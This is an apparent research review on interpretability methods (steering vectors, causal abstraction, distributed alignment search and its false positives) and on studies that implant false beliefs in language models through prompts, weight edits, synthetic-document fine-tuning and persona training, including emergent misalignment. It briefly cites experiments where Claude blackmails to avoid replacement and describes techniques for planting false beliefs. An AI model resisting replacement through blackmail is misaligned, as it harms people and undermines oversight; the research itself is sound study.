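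These vectors kept most of their steering effect when 85% of their numbers were set to zero in Gemma, about 88% in Qwen and about 96% in Llama. On one set of harmful requests, a Llama vector with only 9 of its 3,072 numbers left lost about 5% of its effect. Llama may still store refusal in more than nine units, because the count depends on the coordinates and a few numbers can be enough to trigger a process that involves many more. Deleting 40% of the numbers at random also reduced the effect only slightly, which suggests that the full vectors contain many redundant copies of the signal.

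### What a steering study needs to add

A steering study first needs to report how its change to the activations compares with differences that arise in ordinary text if it is to support a claim about the model's own representation. The Claude blackmail experiments used vectors 5% as long as a typical activation, but the useful comparison is with the gap between Claude's activations on desperate and calm versions of the same emails. If steering works only when the change is much larger than that gap, it may depend on a response that the model never produces otherwise. The function vectors show how large the difference between steering and ordinary text can be.

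The study should also compare the vector with others of the same length, including vectors for different concepts. Random vectors alone are not enough, because in Qwen a random vector had a weak effect while the function vector for the wrong task worked well. Testing several strengths and combinations would show whether the direction keeps its meaning, since Hewitt's direction did not.

A more demanding test keeps the steering fixed and varies the situation, as Shih and colleagues did when they changed the next move. Experimenters could rewrite the emails so that some other drastic step, rather than blackmail, would prevent Claude's replacement. The vector should make that step more likely if it represents desperation, whereas blackmail should rise in both versions if the vector mainly promotes blackmail.

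Even a vector that passes these tests shows only what the model can do with the information. To show that the model uses the information without steering, experimenters need a termination test or an interchange intervention. Interchange interventions avoid oversized vectors, but the new combination of activations may still trigger a pathway that is normally dormant.

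## Swapping internal variables, and false positives

Steering can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so many researchers prefer interchange interventions, such as the carry swap that changed the rule system's answer to 27 + 45 from 72 to 62. Causal abstraction generalises this test into a definition of when a network carries out an algorithm. But a network can pass the test without containing the variable the researcher is looking for.

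### Causal abstraction

A researcher starts with an algorithm that has a few named variables, such as the carry in addition, and an alignment map. The map is a function that converts each activation into a list of numbers and assigns some of those numbers to each variable. It must be invertible so that the researcher can change the list and convert it back into an activation. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if swapping a variable in the algorithm always gives the same answer as swapping the matching numbers in the network.

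*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of symbols and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". One algorithm for this task sets the variable *L* to 1 if the symbols in the first pair match and *R* to 1 if those in the second pair match, then answers "yes" if *L* equals *R*.

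For the symbols AA BC, *L* is 1 and *R* is 0, so the algorithm outputs "no". For DE FF, *L* is 0. If we copy this value of *L* into the run on AA BC, both variables are 0 and the algorithm outputs "yes". A network that implements the algorithm should also switch to "yes" when we copy the part of its activation that represents *L*. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, on new inputs, after which the network's top answer matches the algorithm's output.

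### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger and others had earlier trained a network on this task and found no sets of neurons that matched *L* and *R*. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe a procedure that amounts to the following steps for a single variable:

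1. Choose a variable, a layer and how many numbers will hold the variable. Start with a random rotation.
2. Pick two inputs, called the base and the source. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the variable's value from the source, and record the answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activations at the chosen layer. Replace the chosen numbers in the base's list with the source's, then reverse the rotation.
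4. Let the network finish the base run from the changed activation. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the loss, without changing the network's weights. Repeat with many other pairs of inputs.
6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs kept out of training.

If one number holds the variable, the whole swap reduces to a single formula. Let *v* be the learned direction, scaled to length 1, and let *h*ᵇ and *h*ˢ be the base and source activations. The new activation is

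*h*′ = *h*ᵇ + (*v* · (*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ))*v*

In the toy system that encodes a carry along (1, −1), the activation is (3, 2) for 27 + 45 and (2, 2) for 21 + 43. Scaled to length 1, the direction is about (0.71, −0.71), and the formula turns (3, 2) into (2.5, 2.5). The two numbers are now equal, which is how this system encodes no carry, and their total is still 5, so the swap has replaced the carry and preserved the rest of the activation.

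DAS is a stricter test than a probe because the numbers it finds must change the answer in the right way. But its loss depends only on the final answer, so DAS can succeed by producing that answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

### Any network can match any algorithm

A rotation can find a variable only if the network encodes it along one or a few directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter and colleagues proved that when the map is unrestricted and the swaps are built from actual inputs, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task.

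The theorem needs a few further assumptions. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts. No layer may lose information about the input, and at every layer, each possible answer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

For a single layer that is supposed to hold one variable, the theorem's proof maps every naturally occurring activation to a code, which is a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the input. Such codes exist because there are more real numbers than texts. The number assigned to the variable therefore determines the variable's value, and so does every other number in the code.

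A swap combines one number from the source's code with the rest of the base's code. No actual input has this mixed code, so the proof can convert it back into any activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so every mixed code can have its own.

Someone could use this method to "find" a carry in the adder that only looks up stored answers. Their map would convert the mixed code for 27 + 45 and 21 + 43 into an activation that makes the table output 62, and would similarly produce the required answer for every other pair of sums. The map would then be a second look-up table, and the adder would still have no carry.

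The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. It also doesn't cover untrained networks, since they can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran experiments using invertible neural networks as the nonlinear maps.

They first trained a small network on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes *L* and *R* matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, it matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Their most complex map also scored over 80% on a randomly initialised network, on a task with two possible answers.

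The second task used Pythia language models. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends after Kristi "gave it to", so the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with near-perfect accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. The linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance more closely.

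A flexible map can succeed even with a random network, because the network's activations still contain information about the text and changing them can still change its answer. The map can learn to compute the order of the names and then select an activation that produces the right answer, so the map does the task instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem with probes powerful enough to memorise labels.

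### Generalisation as a constraint

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem, arguing that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues see the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument, and they accept it. Under their minimal definition, a network implements an algorithm if some map gives a researcher the right control over the network. But they add that a claim of implementation can be true and still explain very little.

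They argue that a good explanation also has to predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child passes the task with pairs of shapes and faces. If the child computes "same" and "different" as general relations, they should also pass with arrows. If they fail, the original explanation was too broad. Likewise, an alignment map should still work on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. A map built from the network's own variables has a good chance of passing this test, but one that stores a separate solution for each case does not.

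An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. They trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Ordinary held-out examples did not reveal the problem because they contained familiar names in new combinations.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps in the theorem are hard to find in practice, and say that Sutter and colleagues failed to learn them even with multi-layer networks. That failure seems to have occurred with only one of the three algorithms tested on the task with two pairs, a strange one that copies the first symbol into a variable. The nonlinear maps for the other two reached near-perfect accuracy, so the difficulty of learning such maps does little to prevent false positives.

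The minimal definition may be useful for a general theory of computation, but it can't distinguish look-up from a general rule, because under it the table adder would count as having a carry. The method is informative only if researchers restrict the map in advance, require it to generalise, or both. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the variable is linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade off the map's complexity against its accuracy. Geiger and colleagues favour whatever restriction makes the explanation predictive, and expect that restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

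### Dormant pathways and unnatural activations

Linear maps can't store arbitrary answers as the maps in the theorem do, but they can still produce false positives. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way this happens. Suppose a network's activations differ between two kinds of input along one direction, which later layers ignore. The activations don't differ between ordinary inputs along a second, dormant direction, but an artificial change along it would alter the output. A swap along a diagonal between the two directions uses the difference along the first to move the activation along the second. The output changes as predicted, although neither direction normally carries the variable to the output.

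Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed whether this was an illusion. They argued that a network's real representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses such a direction isn't necessarily misleading.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that any movement along a dormant direction takes the activation outside its natural range. They call such activations divergent and show that ordinary swaps can produce them too. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. If we copy the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will take activations outside any natural range except a box whose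 sides line up with the swapped coordinates. They also found divergence in experiments with difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoders and DAS.

Divergence is often harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, for instance, it doesn't matter that a swap makes the number unusually large. But divergence can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units fires. One of these units computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄ and fires only if the result is above zero. These are the natural activations:

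| Class | Activation | Result for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |

The unit never fires on these inputs. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network now outputs A, as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that is not used to recognise real members of class A.

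Such a change can also go unnoticed if a researcher tests only contexts where the network gives the expected answer. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the altered activation produces the expected answer in some contexts but, in others, produces a third answer, C, that the unaltered network would not give.

### Parasite features

A swap can also mislead when the direction that controls the output is one the model uses in ordinary text. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the gender of a sentence's subject and the number of its verb, which are unrelated in English.

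Suppose that a model has a unit that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and that no later part of the model reads it. The model also has a direction that controls the verb. It writes "is" when an activation's score along this direction is negative and "are" when the score is positive. With some invented numbers, we can write each activation as a gender value followed by a verb score:

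- "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5).
- "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5).

The model correctly continues both sentences with "is". Suppose DAS learns the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes gender with the verb score. Copying from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". Copying from the man's sentence into the woman's subtracts (1, 1) and gives (0, −1.5), so the model writes "is".

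Both results fit an absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The unused gender unit determines which way the swap moves the activation, and the real verb direction makes that movement change the verb. Only the learned direction links the gender unit to the verb direction. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The verb direction, unlike a dormant direction, is active in ordinary text because it also distinguishes "key" from "keys".

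This trick has limits when the map is a rotation, which must read from the source and write to the base along the same direction. If the verb score in the man's sentence were −2, the swap would raise it only to −1, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read along one direction, *r*, and write along another, *w*:

*h*′ = *h*ᵇ + (*r* · (*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ))*w*, where *r* · *w* = 1

With *r* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 2), the same swap adds (2, 4) and raises the score from −2 to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always build a parasite feature if one direction separates two groups of inputs, a different direction controls the output, and each group is clustered tightly enough. A rotation can also build one, but only under stricter conditions.

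They also found parasite features in trained models, using a map that is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting numbers. In Qwen2 1.5B, swaps with this map made the verb required by the absurd rule about 17 times more probable relative to the other verb, compared with about 8 times for a pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a pure rotation did at least as well as the more flexible map, making the required verb about 13 times more probable, so restricting DAS to rotations isn't a reliable safeguard.

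False positives are harder to recognise when the proposed variable is plausible than when the claim is as implausible as gender controlling verb number. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues treats the carry as a plausible internal variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 99% of two-digit additions correctly. Rotations had failed to find this carry. The more flexible map seemed to succeed. For example, one swap changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

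Sutter and colleagues then moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but it was movement along the perpendicular diagonal that changed the answer. When they repeated this test for real subject-verb agreement, each group of inputs lay in the region that produced its own verb.

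They also deleted the two dimensions, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated. A true carry should change the answer only by 10, so the most convincing check was to train new maps that used the same difference between sums to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead. Each of these maps worked at least 96.6% of the time.

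Sutter and colleagues don't formally define when two directions are causally unrelated. Grammar is enough to decide this for gender and verb number. Addition is harder because a carry should affect the answer, so the conclusion there depends on these checks. They also don't show that Llama has no carry, since the model could encode one nonlinearly, but they do show that changing 91 to 81 is not enough to establish that a swap has found the carry.

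### When a part has more effect than the whole

The part of an activation that DAS selects often affects the output more than the whole activation does, which is another sign of trouble. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a 2024 study of sentiment in which copying a whole activation produced 100% of the expected effect and copying one learned direction produced 109.8%. On the benchmark CausalGym, DAS typically has two to three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Researchers have often taken a larger effect as evidence that a method isolates a concept more cleanly.

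Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a simpler explanation. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. Suppose copying one part raises an answer's score by 3 and copying the rest lowers it by 2. Copying everything then raises the score by only 1. The first part has three times the effect of the whole because it leaves out the part that lowers the score. It needn't correspond to a single concept.

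The loss in standard DAS encourages this result because it keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable. For one set of movie reviews, DAS at the final state before the output had 3 times the effect of replacing the entire input in Qwen2.5 0.5B, and between 2.0 and 4.8 times the effect across six small models. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the whole input instead of exceeding it. They tested fourteen models this way, and most of the excess disappeared.

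Their results from inside the network matter more for finding representations. DAS found effects even where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. A researcher who relied on DAS alone could conclude that the variable is stored somewhere that normally contributes nothing measurable to the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide this problem because it records only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

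### Controls

A researcher can catch many of these errors with a few additional measurements. For nonlinear maps, the most informative are tests on new vocabulary and on an untrained copy of the network. If a map performs equally well on the untrained copy, its success is weak evidence of what the network has learned. Comparing maps of increasing complexity also helps, because a variable that only a very flexible map can find needs stronger independent evidence.

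Linear maps need checks for parasite features, and Sutter and colleagues' checks on the carry are a useful template. They test whether the direction that separates the inputs also changes the answer, how the damage from deleting it compares with the damage from random deletions, and whether the same difference can be made to control something arbitrary.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole activation at the same place and reporting its effect beside that of the learned part. Copying the whole activation requires no training, so it can't show an effect that training has added. However, two opposing signals in the activation could cancel out and hide a variable that the model uses.

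Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far swapped activations differ from natural ones and to test the swaps in several contexts. They also discuss moving a swapped activation to the nearest point between natural examples, but that point can itself be unnatural. In their example with three units, the move stops the normally silent unit from firing, but the network still doesn't classify the resulting activation as A, even though it is exactly halfway between two natural A activations.

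Another option is to discourage divergence while the map is being trained. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the loss of DAS:

total loss = DAS loss + *ε* × distance from natural activations

The distance is measured to the average of natural activations in which the variables have the values the swap should produce, and *ε* sets the strength of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In artificial data, replacing the DAS loss with a version of the penalty produced maps that worked better on groups of inputs they had not been trained on.

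Less divergence lowers the risk of activating an unused pathway but doesn't remove it. It also offers only limited protection against parasite features. Swapping in a value from a sentence about a woman can give a sentence about a man the same verb score as an ordinary sentence about several men. That score is natural, even though gender should not have affected it.

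## Saying a belief and holding it: role-play, implanted facts and fine-tuning

Researchers use interchange interventions to look for a single variable, such as the carry in addition, that predictably affects one kind of answer, but a belief should affect many kinds. Someone who thinks cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F will set ovens differently, find fault with ordinary recipes and expect baking equipment to wear out sooner. To find out whether a language model has internalised a false belief or only states it, researchers therefore compare models that make the same claim for different reasons. One may be instructed to make it, another may have been trained on documents that presuppose it, and a third may be playing a character.

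### Belief depth and 24 false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested all three parts of belief depth: generality, robustness under challenge, and similarity to known truths in the activations. They wrote 24 false facts in four classes, grouped by how strongly each conflicts with what the model learned in its original training.

| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
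|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

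For each fact, the researchers also wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, because the claim alone doesn't settle what else would be true there. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same.

They implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. The researchers kept the most effective one.
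- **Mechanistic editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new object, such as the best temperature for baking cakes to 450°F. The researchers split each description into many one-sentence edits.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that were consistent with the fact. Llama then trained on them by predicting the next token, as in its original training. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker before each synthetic document, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

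### Which facts held up

To test how generally the models applied the false facts, Slocum and colleagues gave them practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. They used another model to classify each answer by whether it fitted the false fact or the true one.

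Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, though less well for egregious facts. After training on the gravity documents, the model even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others.

The two successful methods differed in how often models kept the false fact when challenged. In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some defended it with details from the documents, but they gave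 up many of the egregious facts. The model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

Longer reasoning had no consistent effect on whether Qwen3-32B recovered the truth after Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in it. The model reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. In one case it wrote that baking at 350°F is common advice, but still chose 450°F.

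To test whether the models trained on documents were only pretending to believe a false description, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that it was true. This model did well on open questions but, unlike the trained models, did badly once it was also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. This counts against the simplest kind of pretence. However, a pretence that training had built into the weights might be harder to drop than one that depends on a line in the prompt.

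The variety of the documents matters as well as their number. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the models did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about indirect consequences. Two models can give the same answer to "At what temperature should I bake a cake?" while differing in how much else the training changed.

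The results for events after the cutoff are less informative than they look. The researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false versions said they hadn't happened. The unmodified model already favoured many of the false versions.

Generality may also depend on how closely the documents resemble the test. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research report that their models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it directly but didn't use it in later tasks. For example, a document that says EU regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code, while a document about rewriting TypeScript to satisfy EU regulators would be more likely to affect it. Højmark and Scheurer got models to use facts more often by leaving out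 the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages. Their results don't directly conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, because the two teams mainly used different models, but together the results suggest that good recall is weak evidence of a general belief.

### What probes find in implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on statements of general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a success only when the probe labelled the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting and document training both usually succeeded by this measure, except with egregious facts.

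This result complicates the use of truth probes as tests of belief. The probe classified prompted facts as true, but the models abandoned them when challenged. In those models, the probe was probably detecting something that depends on the current prompt, such as what the model should treat as true in this conversation.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe recognised most implanted falsehoods, but with document training it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. No single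 direction that generalised across subjects separated the missed falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

The probe may detect a falsehood for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and part of the probe responded to how normal a statement seemed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject also changes activations in ways that reveal the subject, even in the first few tokens of random text. The 20 implanted true facts partly guard against this problem, because a probe that detected only the effects of training would label them false too.

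Implanted facts don't give tests of belief a known correct answer, because the experimenter knows what the model should believe but not whether it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that checking whether the implanting worked requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief, so errors in those methods carry over.

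### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of document training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Each document came after a prompt that stated the document's false fact in a marked slot. They then put new false facts in the slot and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

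An answer counted as showing belief only if it agreed with the fact and never named the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The trained model invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated, much as models do after training on documents about a single fact. But it gave up its claims more often than those models when a user pushed back.

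Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which shows the words a model is poised to produce, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. The readings were well above normal when the original model processed a false fact in the prompt. In the trained model, they were about as low for false facts as for true ones.

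A further round of training rewarded answers that followed the fact without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose again on several tests, but the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief. The model could have learned to stop naming its source without any change in belief, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge. The lens readings are a more independent check because they played no part in the reward, and they stayed low after this round. They could still miss disbelief that the model doesn't encode as a word.

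The study also found that training on documents about a single fact reduced the model's ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. The model trained on many facts kept most of this ability. Some of the robustness that Slocum and colleagues measured may therefore come from a general loss of the ability to tell real from fictional, which would make a model less likely to reject falsehoods of any kind.

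### Models that play historical figures

Playing a character gives a model another reason to say false things. A model in the role of Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists later stopped believing in. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether such a role changes how the model represents the claim.

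The study used 15 personas, ten real people and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 120 "era-believed" statements, which the persona would have accepted, and 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which the persona would have rejected. Both sets are false by modern standards, so a difference between them can't come from their actual truth.

The researchers put models into character in four ways. Two worked without changing the model's weights, using either a detailed system prompt or a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that did not name the person. The third, persona fine-tuning, trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The fourth, character training, was a longer procedure that started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that fitted this description over its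 usual ones, and then trained on texts in which the character reflects on itself.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful in many other situations. Jan Betley and colleagues had produced it by training models to write insecure code, while Sturgeon's team mainly used bad medical advice. After this training, 6% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

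Judged by Llama's answers, prompting and persona fine-tuning both worked well. Llama answered questions about its name, era and occupation in character 100% of the time with the prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning.

The study used three measures of depth. The first is the lift, which is how far training moves false statements towards true ones on a truth probe. For the second, the experimenters wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They recorded how often the model defended the claim. The third is how often the model reasoned consistently from the claim when they asked a question whose answer depended on it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

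| Training | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model was able to defend its claims: when a statement is true today and the persona would also have accepted it, the model defended it 65% of the time. When a statement was believed in the persona's era but is false today, the model defended it only 0.5% of the time. It often stayed in character when it withdrew such a statement, so it could give up the aether and continue to speak as Darwin.

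Role-play left some trace in the activations. The system prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for the era-believed ones. These still scored close to the era-false statements and far from the true ones.

Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the unmodified model did. Probe scores for truths that the persona's era rejected fell too, but only with a probe retrained on the character-trained model.

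### The calibrated scale and the rotation of truth

Raw probe scores from two models aren't comparable, because each probe has its own zero and its own units. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore converted them to a common scale. If *s* is a statement's score, and *F* and *T* are the average scores of known false and true statements in the same model, then

calibrated score = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

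On the calibrated scale, a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. Suppose that, before training, false statements have an average raw score of −1 and true ones 3, and the claim about the aether scores 0.2. Its calibrated score is 1.2 / 4 = 0.30. After training, the averages are −3 and 5, and the claim scores −0.2, so its calibrated score is 2.8 / 8 = 0.35. The lift is +0.05, even though the raw score fell.

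After persona fine-tuning, era-believed statements averaged 0.43 on this scale, so they must have started at about 0.38, already well above the probe's scores for typical falsehoods. Statements that are true today and the persona would have accepted averaged 0.86.

Fine-tuning can also change the direction that separates true from false in a model's activations. Suppose the activations are lists of two numbers, and the truth direction is (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0.6, 0.8) afterwards. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.6, where 1 would mean no rotation. An activation 5 units along the new direction is (3, 4). A probe that still uses the old direction would score it only 3, even though the model separates true from false as strongly as before.

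In Llama, emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction by about 55 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.58), so the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. To check that the new probes hadn't created the lift, they also scored the misaligned model with the original probe and scale. With these, the lift for statements that deny historical atrocities increased from 0.29 to 0.48.

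Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment changes a model's worldview, while persona fine-tuning selects a character that the model already contains. As support, they cite the smaller rotation after persona fine-tuning, where the similarity was 0.97. But that figure comes from layer 30, while the one for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56. At layer 56, their average similarity was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training. Character training thus rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did, so rotation alone can't show that misalignment is a different kind of change.

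### Comparing the three kinds of training

The lifts in the table were measured on different statements. Those for personas come from claims about things such as the aether. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is an average over the two categories that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The behavioural percentages for the emergently misaligned model come from 390 statements in 13 categories, and the average lift over all 13 is only about +0.11.

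The +0.12 for character training is the difference between the lifts for era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30. At layer 56 this difference was +0.20, compared with −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. On Llama, persona fine-tuning therefore changes the representation of truth least of the three, but the probe results don't establish whether character training or emergent misalignment changes it more.

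Persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment still differ when the amount of training is the same. The researchers trained one Llama model on about 7,000 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, and another on the same number of examples of bad medical advice. The Lovelace model had a lift of +0.17 and defended its false claims 3% of the time. The medical-advice model had a lift of +0.44 and defended its false claims 46% of the time.

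The misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, including simple factual errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". For these errors, however, Llama's lift on the probe was only 0.01. The challenge test alone would suggest that training had changed the model's beliefs about ordinary geography, but the probe shows almost no sign of that.

Sturgeon and colleagues describe this behaviour as general rigidity, but Llama defended misaligned falsehoods (56%) more often than true statements (35%). Training on bad advice may instead have taught the model to prefer wrong answers. Such a model would defend falsehoods and readily abandon truths, whatever it represented internally. The tests don't distinguish this from belief. One way to distinguish them would be to give the model a reason to be accurate, such as a bet it can win only with the right answer, and see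 whether its replies change.

The two kinds of evidence agree better for persona fine-tuning. Across 1,800 era-believed statements, the model was more likely to defend those with higher probe scores when challenged. The defence rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation within each persona averaged *r* = 0.21, so the probe score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the model defends a statement.

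Some statements are more plausible than others, which could raise both the probe score and the defence rate. But the correlation was still 0.15 when the researchers used the change in each score during training. A more serious problem is that they measured the probe scores at layer 30. They had trained the probes on plain text, and when they tested the Llama probe on statements in chat format, it separated true from false well at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. For emergent misalignment, there was no such correlation (*r* = −0.05).

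### What else a truth probe could be measuring

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might track how plausible a statement is, or how well it fits the surrounding text. Earlier tests with negated sentences showed that some truth probes can distinguish truth from probable wording, but those tests used simple facts about cities and translations, and a discarded scientific theory is a different kind of falsehood. A probe trained on one subject may also miss the truth direction for another. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites evidence that the angles between probe directions predict how well a probe transfers to a new subject.

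The persona study addressed one alternative explanation, that the probe measures whether the character would endorse a statement. A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95% accuracy, so the activations contain that information. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a similarity of −0.003. When the researchers removed this direction from Llama's activations after character training, 61% of the difference in lift between the two kinds of statement remained. Endorsement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this result doesn't rule out plausibility in general.

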